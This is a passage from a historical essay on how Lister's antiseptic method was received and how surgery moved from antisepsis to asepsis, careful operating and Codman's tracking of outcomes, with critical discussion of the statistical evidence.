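Conditions at the hospital had also changed. Lister's main accident ward stood on the ground floor, beside a burial pit from the 1849 cholera epidemic. About 1867 the managers found coffins a few inches below the surface, treated the pit with carbolic acid and quicklime, covered it with more earth and pulled down a wall that had trapped the bad air. Lister agreed that this must have helped. The article *Antiseptic Surgery* nevertheless later stated that his two sets of results came from the same hospital "under identical conditions".

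Lister reasonably answered that his wards had already been free of blood poisoning, gangrene and erysipelas (a spreading skin infection) for nine months when the managers opened the pit. In the same period, another surgeon's accident ward, twelve feet away across a passage, became so deadly that the managers closed it. Lister also relaxed his other precautions as his wards grew healthier. He sometimes put two children in one bed and let the nurses keep one fire burning instead of two, and for three years the staff skipped the annual cleaning. If better hygiene explained his results, these changes should have made them worse.

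The mix of patients had also changed, because Lister now tried to save limbs he would once have amputated without hesitation. This probably left him with the worst injuries to amputate, which would make his later results look poorer than they were. But patients who died after an attempt to save the limb did not appear in the amputation table. The quarry labourer was one such patient, and Lister had thought amputation would certainly kill him.

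Lister gave no figures for 1865, because the hospital records were "unfortunately imperfect". Tröhler suspects this was a pretext, since only 9% of arm amputations across the whole infirmary were fatal that year, and a good year before antisepsis would have narrowed the contrast with the years after it. Nobody can now recover Lister's own results for 1865. But if he did 17 amputations, as in 1864, and two of those patients died, the p-value for the whole comparison would rise from 0.004 to about 0.03. If none died, it would rise to 0.08. *The Present Position of Antiseptic Surgery* (1891), a later admiring account, repeated the death rate of 45.7% as if it covered all three years from 1864 to 1866.

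In 1982 the historian David Hamilton used the infirmary's annual reports to calculate death rates for arm amputations by all its surgeons. The table shows Hamilton's rates, as reproduced by Tröhler, beside Lister's own counts.

| Year | Death rate, whole infirmary | Lister's wards: deaths / amputations |
|---|---|---|
| 1864 | 25% | 4 / 7 |
| 1865 | 9% | no figures |
| 1866 | 35% | 2 / 5 |
| 1867 | 60% | 0 / 3 |
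| 1868 | 59% | 0 / 3 |
| 1869 | 34% | 1 / 6 |

(Tröhler gives 15% for 1864 elsewhere in his article.) Hamilton also showed that the rate had varied widely in earlier years: it was between 0 and 30% around 1845, 65 to 75% in the mid-1850s, and 23%, 50% and 12% in 1861, 1862 and 1863. Surgeons knew that hospital infections came in waves, and some years without antisepsis had been as good as Lister's years with it. A surgeon who adopted any new practice after a bad spell could expect better results soon afterwards.

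The infirmary's death rate fell slowly to about 15% by 1895, with peaks as high as 37% between 1873 and 1875. Hamilton suggested that it fell because patients were better fed and so resisted infection better. Real wages were rising in Britain, fewer people in Glasgow were dying of typhus, a disease of poverty, and the infirmary was admitting fewer patients with the ulcers that accompany a poor diet.

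Tröhler concludes that Lister's figures are much less convincing when set beside those for the whole infirmary. But the infirmary's figures arguably also support Lister. Waves of infection and better food should have affected every surgeon's patients, yet in 1867 and 1868 the infirmary's death rate rose while his fell. At the infirmary's rates, Lister should have lost five or six of his twelve patients in the antiseptic years, but he lost one. The comparison is rough because Hamilton counted only operations after injuries, Lister also included operations for disease, and the infirmary's figures include Lister's own. It still makes better nutrition an unlikely explanation for the sudden improvement in his wards, even if better nutrition explains much of the slow improvement up to 1895.

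Contemporaries noticed that results in Lister's wards differed from those in the rest of the hospital. A French journal quoted in *Carbolic Acid* (1870) claimed that deaths in Lister's hospital had increased since he began using the acid. Lister replied that year that deaths among all four surgeons' patients had fallen by at least a fifth. The two sides may have counted different operations and years. Some of Lister's colleagues had used the acid on fractures since 1866, so a high death rate in their wards could mean that they used it less thoroughly than Lister did, or that his success owed less to the acid than he thought.

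Worboys reports that Joseph Coats, who had studied under Lister, considered "carefulness in dressing and operating" the most important thing he had learned from him. A surgeon who inspects every wound daily and trains his assistants to do the same may well lose fewer patients whatever he puts on the dressing, so Lister's figures could not separate the effect of the acid from the effect of the care.

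### The critics

Thomas Nunneley, a senior surgeon in Leeds, made the weakest attack. Speaking to the British Medical Association in 1869, he denied that germs caused wound infection and said that his colleagues had tried the method and given it up. He complained that Lister ignored the patient's age, habits, strength and state of mind, and that Lister asked surgeons only to apply the acid "in full faith – for that is as essential as the acid itself". Lister answered that Nunneley, by his own admission, had never tried the treatment. He also produced a letter from Nunneley's Leeds colleague T. Pridgin Teale, who wrote that surgeons there trusted the treatment as much as ever.

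In 1868 and 1869, thirteen surgeons at ten London hospitals reported in The Lancet on their use of carbolic acid. Some were enthusiastic, others found it useless or had stopped using it, and several preferred zinc chloride. They described single cases in general terms and gave no totals, so their reports could neither confirm nor refute Lister's claims.

William Savory of St Bartholomew's Hospital in London made a better argument in 1879. He did not reject the germ theory, but he asked why exposed wounds healed every day if germs in the air were enough to cause infection. He thought the patient's power of resistance mattered as much as the germs did, and he often used a plain bread poultice, which patients found comfortable. He also complained that after twelve years Lister had still not published statistics comparing antisepsis with other methods. Parkes reported in *Abstract of Address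 Delivered at Opening of Course of Lectures* that Savory roused an enthusiasm seldom seen in a British audience, and attributed much of it to his manner of speaking.

Lawson Tait, the critic with the best results, had learned to operate with cold water and strict cleanliness. In 1868, aged 23, he reported on twelve compound fractures that might have been expected to heal without pus. Only two had produced any, the two he had treated with the acid paste exactly as Lister recommended. Later, in Birmingham, he removed hundreds of ovaries. He reported three deaths in one series of a hundred operations without Lister's precautions, and in 1886 he reported 139 consecutive operations with no deaths.

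Lister's supporters also reported series without deaths. In *Looking Back* (1933), a doctor who had heard one of the debates as a young man recalled John Wood of King's College telling the meeting that he had operated on 137 hernias in a year by Lister's methods, with no deaths and no pus. By the rule of three, Tait's 139 operations and Wood's 137 were each compatible with a true death rate of up to about 2%. Comparing the two series cannot show whether carbolic acid made a difference, because the surgeons, patients and operations all differed.

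Tait's results showed that a surgeon could open the abdomen with few deaths and no carbolic acid, which disproved any claim that the acid was indispensable. But they did not show that Lister's patients would have been as safe without it. Tait's patients with ovarian tumours came to him for planned operations, while many of Lister's had been crushed by carts or factory machinery and reached him hours later with dirt in their wounds.

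Tait also tried something closer to an experiment, weakening the carbolic acid in steps over more than two years until he was using pure water, and comparing how smoothly his patients recovered. He reported in 1882 that recovery improved as the acid grew weaker, and he stopped using it. The printed summary of his address contained no numbers, so readers could not check the result. It also omitted how he chose the strength each patient received.

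Lister's defenders made comparisons with similar faults. *Antiseptic Surgery* set Lister's death rate of 5% in Edinburgh, where he moved in 1869, against nearly 18% for Spence, a surgeon at the same hospital who did not use Lister's method. But recorded deaths from infection among Spence's patients came to only 2.4%, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. The article supposed that the true number of infections was much larger, though it is just as possible that Spence operated on sicker patients.

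### The trial nobody ran

The Lancet repeatedly proposed that a teaching hospital settle the dispute by setting aside one ward for antisepsis alone and comparing its results with those of another ward in the same years. A French surgeon, Anthelme Richerand, had proposed a similar idea in 1825. According to Tröhler, nobody seems to have made the comparison as The Lancet described it.

For an effect as big as the one Lister reported, the sample-size formula given earlier requires only 36 patients in each ward. But a single outbreak in one ward could have decided the result, as the fate of the accident ward next to Lister's shows, so the hospital would have had to swap the treatments between the wards after some months or use several pairs of wards. Victorian surgeons did not have the formula, but many understood how to make a fair comparison. In the 1870s and 1880s they told one another in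 print to compare like with like, count every case, and have an independent person keep the records.

The reason the idea failed is unclear. Each senior surgeon ran his own wards and answered to no one for his choice of dressing. Convinced followers of Lister would have thought it wrong to leave a ward untreated, and convinced opponents would have objected to burning patients with acid. When Tait called for planned experiments in 1890, he answered the complaint that they hampered a surgeon's liberty of action by saying that the liberty surgeons then had was really licence.

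Lister did not want the trial or the figures. He held that "statistics can be made to prove anything or nothing", and after 1870 he returned to relying mostly on case histories. *Abdominal Surgery and Listerism*, a hostile account of one of his later addresses, complained that he gave no statistics even when his own disciples expected them. The historian Thomas Schlich, in a 2020 paper summarised by McGill University, found that Lister considered compiling statistics a waste of his time. Schlich argues that this was less strange than it now seems, because Lister trusted a combination of laboratory experiments and closely observed cases. If an experiment shows that germs cause decay and that acid kills germs, each wound that heals cleanly under the acid seems to confirm a known law, and counting cases seems unnecessary.

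Lister's favourite demonstration used flasks of boiled urine. In a flask with a straight open neck, the urine turned cloudy and foul within days. In one with a long curved neck, which let in air but trapped dust, it stayed clear for six months. When Lister moved to London in 1877, he and his wife carried the flasks on their laps on the train. Gamgee accepted the result but questioned what it proved about surgery, since living tissue does not behave like urine in a bottle. His objection was sound, because the experiment made it likely that something in the air caused decay but could not show whether carbolic acid did an injured patient more good than harm, or more good than soap and water.

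In 1875 Lister told doubters that they did not have to believe in living germs as long as they followed his method exactly. This probably won him some followers, but it also weakened his reason for doing without statistics, because a surgeon who adopted the method without the theory could judge it only by its results.

Lister was right that the statistics of his time proved little, because both sides compared different patients, operations and years, and anyone could find a series of cases that supported his opinion. A ward trial would have removed several of these faults, but Lister did nothing to arrange one, although he had strong reason to want a clear answer.

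### Failure as a sign of carelessness

When other surgeons reported poor results, Lister usually blamed how they had applied the method. In 1870 he warned against "a loose and trifling style" of trying the treatment, which he believed raised the death rate. Teale wrote from Leeds that any lack of success there could fairly be blamed on imperfect observance of Lister's rules. Lister judged his own department the same way, tracing the two cases of blood poisoning he recorded in the three antiseptic years to mistakes. In one, a new house surgeon assumed that Lister would amputate a crushed hand and left it overnight without proper treatment. In the other, a stump decayed "through mismanagement".

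Lister may have been right about all of these cases. On his theory, a single surviving germ could multiply and infect the whole wound, so a surgeon who followed nearly all of the method correctly might still protect the patient very little. James Coats, a house surgeon whom Lister considered able, accepted the theory when he took up his post but still needed practice before anyone could rely on him. Surgeons who had only read about the treatment must often have done it badly.

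But the same reply would have been available if the acid had been useless. Nobody recorded how carefully each dressing had been done before the outcome was known, and the usual evidence of a mistake was the decay of the wound, which was the failure the mistake was meant to explain. If every failure is blamed on the person using the method, no set of results can count against the method. Lister did not go quite that far. He conceded that even careful treatment could fail where a diseased joint already had infected channels leading to the skin, and that his own large leg amputations had repeatedly gone wrong for reasons he had not yet overcome.

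To test such a claim, an observer has to score how well each step was done before anyone knows the result, and then count every patient, including those whose treatment was poorly carried out. The scores would show whether careful dressing led to fewer infections, and the full count would show what results an ordinary surgeon with ordinary assistants could expect, as opposed to Lister himself. A surgeon in Leeds might reasonably have declined a method that worked only under Lister's supervision.

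### Resistance or reasonable doubt

Lister's followers attributed the opposition to age and pride. His nephew and biographer, Rickman Godlee, wrote of middle-aged London surgeons who took comfort in Savory's speech as they lost their old faith. Brown finds some truth in this, since Nunneley and two other opponents were about 58 in 1867. Pride may have played some part, but age does not account for the most effective critics. Savory was less than five months older than Lister, Gamgee was a year younger, and Tait was 18 years younger.

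Recent historians have judged Lister's critics less harshly. Worboys holds that they had "very good reasons", given what surgeons then knew. Many surgeons never accepted the system, and others adopted only the parts they liked. Tröhler reports Worboys's view that there was no sudden revolution in surgery, and that Lister's admirers created the story of one after 1880. Pennington (1995), in *Listerism, its Decline and its Persistence*, likewise traces the story to the physicist John Tyndall in 1881 and to Lister's assistant William Watson Cheyne. The story persists in *Joseph Lister (1827-1912)*, a recent medical review that sets out to highlight his "indisputable contribution".

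The evidence supports the kinder view of Lister's critics for most of the 1870s. A careful reader of Lister's papers could have concluded that something in his wards was saving lives without knowing whether it was the acid or the care, or which of the many versions of the treatment to adopt. The critics were also right about some details. Lister came to doubt the spray and, according to *Abdominal Surgery and Listerism*, admitted the "unfortunate character" of carbolic acid.

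The critics had reasonable doubts, but they could have done more to resolve them. Savory, who demanded comparative statistics from Lister, was a surgeon at a large London hospital and could have helped to collect them. In 1868, thirteen London surgeons had enough patients for a comparison but published anecdotes instead. Most of these men were uncertain about the acid, and it was easier not to use it, because it meant sore hands, extra dressings and a new set of instructions every year or two. A surgeon who did not use it would not have stood out either, since infection after an operation was common and his colleagues did not hold him responsible for it.

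## How antiseptic and aseptic surgery became normal practice, 1875 to 1910

The Aberdeen surgeon Alexander Ogston became convinced of antisepsis in five minutes. Soon after Lister moved to Edinburgh in 1869, Ogston visited Hector Cameron's wards at the Glasgow Royal Infirmary and examined a knee joint that a surgeon had opened. He expected a fatal inflammation and found none. Pennington quotes him recalling that he felt like sitting down and covering his face to think about what it meant. Back in Aberdeen, he used the carbolic spray so freely that students wrote a comic verse about it.

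Lister's amputation figures had left many surgeons doubtful, but one knee could persuade Ogston because he was sure what would normally have happened to it. If nine in ten opened joints became badly inflamed under ordinary treatment, three in a row would stay clean by luck only once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But more than half of amputation patients survived under ordinary treatment. At a death rate of 45%, three in a row would survive by luck about one time in six, so a visitor who met them would learn very little. The main weakness of a ward visit was that the host chose which patients to show.

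Lister partly met that objection in August 1875, at the British Medical Association's meeting in Edinburgh. Surgeons watched him operate from start to finish, and the published account of the demonstrations also reported how each patient had fared since. In October 1877, soon after moving to London, he opened the knee of Francis Smith, who had broken his kneecap two weeks earlier, and wired the pieces together. Smith had agreed reluctantly. He could have lived with a badly healed kneecap, but an infected knee joint might have killed him.

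Worboys points out that Lister's 1883 address on the kneecap operation was mainly a lesson in wiring bones. The operation later became a symbol of Lister's victory, and in 1960 the BBC re-enacted it to show that antisepsis had ended the threat of hospital disease, but the address itself described where to drill and how to pass the wire. Lister also reported that a man whose upper arm he had repaired was swinging a hammer in a shipyard again. Any surgeon who wanted to do such operations had to learn antisepsis first.

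The technique was hard to learn from print, so trained people carried it from one hospital to another. William Watson Cheyne, who had been Lister's student and then his dresser, followed him to London and in 1882 published a manual with drawings of the surgeon's hands at work. Thomas Smith of St Bartholomew's Hospital in London visited Lister in 1875 and arranged for his own house surgeon to train in Edinburgh. Smith used the method only where he expected trouble, as in compound fractures, deep abscesses and operations on large joints. He did not use it for ordinary amputations because he thought the results in a healthy hospital were already satisfactory.

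### The German clinics

Surgeons in the German-speaking countries took up antisepsis more readily than those in Britain. An 1875 editorial in The Lancet said that only enthusiasts with time on their hands followed the minute details of Lister's method there. Richard von Volkmann, professor at Halle, was the first to use antisepsis in Germany, according to his obituary, *Professor Richard Von Volkmann* (1890). Schlich's *Farmer to industrialist* (2013) describes its acceptance in Germany as "rapid and emphatic". The American doctor Caldwell, in *Surgery on the Continent of Europe* (1887), recalled that on a tour nine years earlier he had found Lister's full apparatus in use in Vienna and Berlin.

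Schlich suggests two likely reasons. Experimental science had high prestige in German medicine, which favoured a method that came with a laboratory theory. University surgeons also worked in large hospitals with a strict hierarchy, which made it easier to spread a demanding routine. In an 1886 letter printed in *Abstracts and Gleanings*, a visitor to Ernst von Bergmann's clinic in Berlin wrote that "there is but one mind" in the hospital. Bergmann had no board to consult, chose his own assistants and trained his own nurses. His junior surgeons had to follow the routine he required, even if the evidence did not convince them. Since both conditions were present in the German clinics, their example cannot show which mattered more.

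Antisepsis still conflicted with the usual idea of a great surgeon. Johann Nepomuk von Nussbaum of Munich explained in 1879 that the difficulty lay in constant attention, not manual skill. Sceptics scoffed that it took no genius to wash one's hands or lay a piece of silk on a wound, and called the Listerians pedants. In 1881 Volkmann more flatteringly likened the modern surgeon to a manufacturer, from whom the public expected good products, and the surgeon of the past to a farmer, who had to accept whatever harvest the weather allowed. This comparison gave modern surgeons credit for clean wounds and responsibility for infected ones.

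The surgical clinic in Berlin changed abruptly when Bergmann took over in 1882. His predecessor, Bernhard von Langenbeck, had been known for speed. According to a story told by the young surgeon Carl Ludwig Schleich, an American visitor turned away to sneeze during one of Langenbeck's amputations and missed it. Bergmann introduced rules for every detail, and Schleich felt that pedantry had replaced genius. Bergmann also argued that surgeons should test precautions in the laboratory and not judge them by clinical success alone. Hermann Kümmell of Hamburg did so in 1886, when he showed a meeting of German surgeons the bacteria he had grown from hands disinfected with carbolic acid and with mercuric chloride.

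With a culture dish, surgeons could learn within days whether germs were present, without comparing death rates. The test did not show whether those germs would harm a patient. In 1883, John Duncan found microorganisms in 40% of antiseptically treated wounds that looked healthy. This could mean that the antiseptic was failing, or that many of the organisms were harmless.

### The United States and President Garfield

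Lister travelled to Philadelphia in 1876 to explain his method at an international medical congress. That year, a reviewer of the French handbook *Chirurgie Antiseptique* wrote that American physicians were so used to "rushing things" that few had given the method much attention. Samuel Gross of Philadelphia, one of the country's most prominent surgeons, dismissed Lister's method.

On 2 July 1881 Charles Guiteau shot President James Garfield at a railway station in Washington. D. Willard Bliss, who took charge of the case, explored the wound in Garfield's back with a finger and then a probe, and two eminent consultants later also put their fingers into it. None of them found the bullet. An infected channel spread down towards the hip, until the doctors could pass a tube twelve inches into it. Garfield's weight fell from 210 pounds to 130, and he died on 19 September. Guiteau admitted the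 shooting but blamed the physicians for the death.

Some writers largely agree with him. Hasselgren (2026) blames the death largely on the doctors' refusal to apply Lister's teaching, while a PBS article says there is "a grain of truth" in the charge but calls for a more nuanced view. In *Yes, I shot the President, but his physicians killed him*, the surgeons Ehrhardt and O'Leary (2017) argue that exploring a gunshot wound with a finger was standard practice and that many American surgeons had not accepted antisepsis. They also list other factors that contributed to the death, including untreated blood loss, starvation and pneumonia.

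Robert Reyburn, one of Garfield's doctors, insisted more than a decade afterwards that they had dressed the wound antiseptically throughout and used the carbolic spray at every daily dressing. He was defending his own conduct, and careful dressings could not remove the germs that unwashed fingers had carried into the wound on the first day. But if he was even partly right, the case was closer to the partial use of Lister's method that was common in America at the time than to a simple refusal of it.

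It is also doubtful that Garfield's death changed American practice much. In a magazine debate that December, the physician William Hammond complained that Garfield's doctors had explored the wound too little. John Ashhurst of Philadelphia defended them and added that he was no great admirer of "Listerism".

Andrews's *The Present State of Opinion on Antiseptic Surgery in the United States* described practice in Chicago, Philadelphia and New York eight months after President Garfield died. Most surgeons accepted the main principles but not Lister's full method. In New York, nearly all used some antiseptic dressing, but very few followed Lister strictly. Gross was still on record as ridiculing the system. One Chicago hospital had started doing every operation and dressing under the spray three or four years earlier, but had already stopped. Andrews did not mention Garfield, and much of the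 change he described had begun before the shooting.

More surgeons still accepted the principle than could apply it well. In 1883 the army surgeon W. S. Tremaine wrote in *Antiseptic Surgery* that average practitioners put antiseptics on wounds with no clear idea of why, and often did harm. A year later *Antisepsis from the Later Standpoint*, a medical editorial, took for granted that the surgeon's main aim was to prevent wound poisoning and called the choice of method "largely a matter of taste". In 1890 the Georgia surgeon Benedict, in *Aseptic vs. Antiseptic Surgery*, addressed colleagues who had graduated before 1880 and, like him, could learn the new surgery only by trying it and failing. The change in American surgery thus looks more like a gradual spread through cities, manuals and younger graduates than a response to one famous death.

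### From killing germs to keeping them out

By then laboratory tests had weakened confidence in carbolic acid. In 1881 the German bacteriologist Robert Koch tested it on anthrax spores, which are unusually hard to kill. Surgeons commonly relied on a 2% solution to disinfect their hands and instruments in seconds or minutes. Koch found that a 2% solution failed to kill the spores in a week, and that a 5% solution needed more than a day. The bacteria that usually infected wounds were easier to kill, so the acid still had some use, but surgeons could no longer assume that a quick dip destroyed everything. Many switched to mercuric chloride, which killed the spores within minutes but irritated skin, corroded metal instruments and sometimes poisoned patients.

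Lister told a congress in Berlin in 1890 that he felt ashamed of having recommended the spray to destroy germs in the air. At the same congress, Bergmann's assistant Curt Schimmelbusch demonstrated asepsis, which relied mainly on heat. Staff boiled instruments for five minutes in water with a little washing soda to prevent rust, and put dressings and gowns in a steam steriliser. To show that heat worked, Schimmelbusch used a bacterium that turns blue as it grows, so spectators could see the result without a microscope. A reporter for The Lancet called the clinic's results excellent but thought the mass of dressings "clumsy and wasteful".

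Pennington attributes the change from antisepsis to asepsis mainly to the new bacteriology and the harm that antiseptics did to patients and surgical staff. Carbolic acid hurt surgeons' hands and entered their bodies in amounts large enough to discolour their urine. Asepsis relieved some of this burden, because a surgeon could wash with soap and water instead of the acid and pick up instruments that someone else had already boiled. Much of the work now took place before the operation, when it did not keep the surgeon or the patient waiting.

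But asepsis left less room for error. Lister objected in 1891 that a dressing sterilised only by heat contained nothing to counteract a slip, and so demanded "an almost impossible degree of care". The surgeon Johann von Mikulicz, who favoured asepsis, agreed that even the smallest mistake would have bad consequences. *Making the medical mask* recounts how surgeons searched for remaining gaps during the 1890s and added gloves, gowns and masks to close them. The Austrian surgeon Alexander Fraenkel mocked the result in 1898 as a whole costume with bonnet and veil. More seriously, he objected that wounds full of germs often healed perfectly, while bruised tissue and pooled blood made infection more likely.

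### Three British hospitals in the 1890s

Pennington used hospital accounts, reports and lecture notes to trace the change at Aberdeen Royal Infirmary and two London hospitals, St Thomas's and St Bartholomew's. The table shows when the main equipment arrived and when abdominal operations began a rapid and lasting rise.

| Hospital | Heat sterilisation | Abdominal operations begin to rise |
|---|---|---|
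| St Bartholomew's | Instrument boiler and steam steriliser in April 1893 | 1891–92 |
| St Thomas's | Autoclave (pressurised steam) by 1894 | 1894–95 |
| Aberdeen | Instrument boiler ordered in 1892, steam steriliser probably in 1897 | 1899–1900 |

Pennington concludes that asepsis at least helped surgeons to do more abdominal operations. The timing supports this best at St Thomas's. At St Bartholomew's the rise began before the steam steriliser arrived, in the year Harrison Cripps, an early user of asepsis, started abdominal surgery in a theatre of his own. At Aberdeen the rise came only after Ogston retired and gave up the small theatre he had reserved for such operations. St Thomas's also increased its operating afternoons from two a week in 1893 to six in 1895. Staff, space and working hours changed along with the equipment, so the figures do not show how much of the rise was due to sterilisation.

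Henry Butlin of St Bartholomew's came closer to a test, though he had not planned one. In June 1892 he set out to learn how far he could relax the strictest precautions. He still used carbolic acid on instruments and skin, but at first he sponged and dressed wounds with unsterilised cotton wool. Few patients died, yet 29 of his 61 wounds produced pus. The number fell sharply once he could sterilise the wool. This compared earlier patients with later ones and involved few cases, but pus was common enough for one surgeon to notice the difference within a year. The improvement did not make him rely on heat. In his second year he boiled his instruments but otherwise depended heavily on mercury compounds.

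Other staff also took on some of the work. At St Thomas's the sister in charge of a case packed the dressings into glass jars, and the hospital pharmacist ran the autoclave. By 1899 the surgeon, the anaesthetist, the students and the nurses all wore sterilised gowns that fastened at the back. A reviewer of *Bacteriology and Surgical Technique for Nurses* (1901) wrote that nurses had to know the "why and wherefore" of asepsis. Private surgeons could afford the equipment too. Henry Gray of Aberdeen, who had trained in Germany, put the initial cost at £12 to £16 and said that an ordinary fish kettle would do for boiling instruments.

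Hospitals could now use tests to detect carelessness before anyone knew how the patient would fare, whereas Lister had usually inferred it from an infected wound. In about a year the laboratory at St Thomas's examined water from the operating theatres 51 times and tested sponges, towels and other materials 40 times. At St Bartholomew's in 1898, staff snipped bits of skin from the fingers of surgeons, students and nurses and tried to grow bacteria from them.

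Habit was harder to change. In 1896 the reviewer of *A Manual of the Modern Theory and Technique of Surgical Asepsis* complained that many surgeons thought their responsibility ended once they had dipped their fingers in a strong chemical. Teachers at St Thomas's warned students and nurses that a quick dip was worthless because the chemical needed longer to work.

Ogston was slow to make the second change, from antisepsis to asepsis. His own research in the early 1880s cast doubt on the protection the spray gave, yet around 1890 he still listed it among the requirements for an operation. Pennington suggests that a surgeon could adapt to one great change in a career but not two. Butlin, born in the same decade as Ogston, was also cautious, while men born from 1850 onwards adopted asepsis more easily. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only about seven surgeons.

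### Gloves

Rubber gloves were first used in surgery to protect the wearer. *Hospital and Institutional News* relates that in about 1890 a nurse working with William Halsted at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore developed a skin inflammation from mercuric chloride, and that he had thin gloves made for her. His assistants began to wear them for the same reason, and Halsted wore them to open joints. His pupil Joseph Bloodgood began wearing them at every operation to protect patients only in December 1896. Surgeons also wore operating coats as protection against blood and acid before anyone sterilised the coats.

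Many surgeons disliked gloves. G. R. Fowler told a meeting in New York that they dulled the sense of touch, caught on the needle and tore in almost any operation, according to *Gloves in Operative Surgery* (1902). He added that hands sweated inside them and brought bacteria to the surface of the skin, so a torn glove could be worse than none. In 1900 a pair of rubber gloves cost 3s. 6d., more than twice as much as cotton ones, and staff at Bellevue Hospital in New York had to pack every finger with gauze before boiling the gloves for twenty minutes, as *The Sterilisation of Rubber Gloves* (1900) describes.

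Surgeons tried several compromises over gloves. Those at St Thomas's generally wore cotton gloves and kept rubber ones for infected cases. The Swiss surgeon Theodor Kocher changed his cotton gloves at least six times during one bowel operation in 1906. *A Substitute for Rubber Gloves in Surgery* (1905) describes another surgeon who dipped his hands in a solution that dried to an elastic film. As late as 1912, *The Gloves-Bill* carried the subtitle "All-Gloves Versus No Gloves".

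Surgeons who complained that gloves dulled their sense of touch were probably right about their own experience, since they had learned to operate with bare hands. Halsted's assistants, who had worn gloves from early in their training, lost no dexterity, and some felt unsure without them. A trial by an experienced surgeon therefore made gloves seem a greater lasting hindrance than they were, because some of the awkwardness came from changing a habit.

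### The careful surgeon

The great reward for this extra work was that surgeons could operate on parts of the body they had seldom dared to open. In an oration reported in *Evolution in Surgery* (1895), the London surgeon Pearce Gould recalled that thirty years earlier surgeons had divided the body into areas where they might operate and areas where they might not. Those boundaries had since disappeared. Infection, once a misfortune that could follow any operation, was now an obstacle to operations that surgeons very much wanted to do. Preventing it expanded their practice as well as saving their patients.

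Many of the new operations were slow. A visitor to Kocher's clinic in 1887 watched him spend more than an hour removing a goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland in the neck, and use all 60 or 70 of the clinic's forceps to control the bleeding. Halsted had been a bold and brilliant operator in his youth, but he became so deliberate that colleagues joked that his patients healed before he had finished. Both men worked slowly partly for asepsis and partly because they believed that crushed tissue and collected blood encouraged infection. Fraenkel made much the same point against the preoccupation with germs.

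Schlich shows that the profession's idea of skill changed. The American surgeon Carl Beck wrote in 1895 that a less dexterous surgeon who kept thorough asepsis got better results than an elegant one who prepared carelessly. The English surgeon Frederick Treves wrote in an 1892 textbook that the days of the "brilliant surgeon" were over. Gould recalled that surgeons had once called a colleague with many recoveries "lucky" and blamed God for failures, but now blamed themselves. Surgeons also began to value methods that others could repeat. Halsted kept his trainees for about eight years, and one of them praised his hernia operation because different surgeons could perform it with equally reliable success.

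A reputation for care could now advance a surgeon's career, as a reputation for speed once had. The American brain surgeon Harvey Cushing admired Kocher's operating as work done "for the patient and not the bystander", and praise from such a distinguished observer was itself valuable. Asepsis and the ideal of careful surgery probably strengthened each other. Kocher had argued for slow operating since the 1870s, before most of his colleagues did, but he could operate slowly and safely only because he could control infection.

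As surgery became safer, surgeons were tempted to operate unnecessarily. In 1903 William Henry Bennett warned the Medical Society of London that surgeons too often operated without fully considering whether the patient would benefit in the end. If surgeons respond to a safer operation by performing it on people who do not need it, the resulting deaths offset some of the lives that the precaution saves.

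### The pleas for speed

Slow surgery could also harm patients more directly. *A Plea for Speed in Operating* (1899), in the medical weekly *The Hospital*, reported the American surgeon George Shrady's argument that many deaths after operations were due to shock, which long anaesthesia made worse. Shrady complained of "tediously deliberate" technique and fussy dressings, and said that, other things being equal, patients who spent the least time on the table had far better chances. Such comparisons were seldom equal, because shorter operations were often for simpler diseases. Still, shock was a real danger, and a precaution that prolonged an operation could increase it.

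The writer in The Hospital agreed with Shrady only in part, arguing that surgeons should save time by rehearsing each detail, sharing the sewing and using mechanical aids, but not by leaving wounds half closed or applying dressings badly. A year later, the French surgeon Eugène Doyen impressed visitors to a congress in Paris with his rapid operating and his saying that for the surgeon "time is life". *Speed in Operations* (1900) welcomed electric saws and practised hands but expressed concern about the cinematograph, which recorded every moment a surgeon spent in thought and threatened to bring back spectators who timed operations.

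The American surgeon Robert Morris went furthest, calling in 1907 for a return to rapid operating. His motto was "Get in and get out!", and he proposed about fifteen minutes for an average abdominal operation. He argued that speed reduced exposure to germs and anaesthetics, and blamed antisepsis, asepsis and anaesthesia for encouraging surgeons to dawdle. He considered gloves useless and predicted that surgeons trained in them would never match the "wizard-like work" of some older operators. Most leading surgeons rejected his advice and continued to operate slowly.

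*Rapidity in Operating*, an editorial reprinted in 1907, accepted that shock depended more on operating time than on anything else, but denied that one speed suited every case. A surgeon should close a bowel perforated by typhoid as fast as he safely could, because the patient might die on the table. If he removed a cancerous breast in the same hurry, he might leave a few diseased cells in the armpit. Everyone in the theatre could see how long he took, but nobody would know for about three years whether he had removed all of the cancer.

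## Outcome tracking and anaesthesia monitoring, 1910 to 1999

In 1910, most American hospitals did not know how their patients were doing a year after an operation, because no one was responsible for finding out. Ernest Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, thought a hospital should follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked and, if it had not, find out why. He called this the end result system. *The End Results of Health Care* (Donabedian, 1989) recounts that the idea preoccupied Codman so much that he consulted two psychiatrist friends about his sanity.

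### The end result system

*A Study in Hospital Efficiency* (Codman, 1918) describes a card kept for each patient. The surgeon briefly noted the symptoms, the diagnosis on which he based the treatment, what he did, any complications and the final diagnosis. Staff added the patient's condition each year afterwards. The card therefore showed whether the surgeon had diagnosed the problem correctly before operating and whether the patient recovered.

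The chief surgeon would read the new cards once a week and mark each imperfect result with its cause. Codman estimated that this would take an hour for a service of 60 beds, though tracing former patients took much more work. A committee of trustees (members of the hospital's governing board), doctors and administrators would then decide what to change. The table gives his list of causes, with an example of each from the small private hospital he opened in 1911.

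| Cause of an imperfect result | Example from Codman's hospital |
|---|---|
| Lack of skill or knowledge | Small hernias in the scars of appendix operations |
| Lack of judgment | Operations on very sick patients who then died |
| Lack of care or equipment | Minor wound problems, such as pus around a stitch |
| Wrong diagnosis | Opening the abdomen for a stomach cancer that proved inoperable |
| The patient's disease | Cancers that came back |
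| The patient's refusal of treatment | A woman who put off removal of an ovarian cyst until it had ruptured and cancer had spread |
| Calamity that nobody knew how to prevent | A sudden death during recovery from a kidney operation |

Codman published all 337 cases from the hospital's first five years. A British reviewer called the notes on success and failure "extraordinarily frank" (*A Study of the "End Result" System*, The Hospital, 1918). Alpha Omega Alpha (2025), an American medical honour society, reports 123 adverse outcomes, but Codman marked flaws as slight as overlapping skin at the edge of a wound. He operated on 260 of the patients himself. Five of them (1.9%) died in the hospital, and none died of infection.

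These were good results, but they were not enough to measure his skill as a surgeon. With five deaths in 260 operations, his true death rate could have been anywhere from about 0.6% to 4.4%. His death rate also depended on which patients he chose. By his own count, 141 patients had died after the roughly 2,000 operations he had done at Massachusetts General, a death rate of about 7%. That was more than three times the rate in these 260 operations, probably in large part because the hospital had given him, as a junior surgeon, its most serious night-time emergencies.

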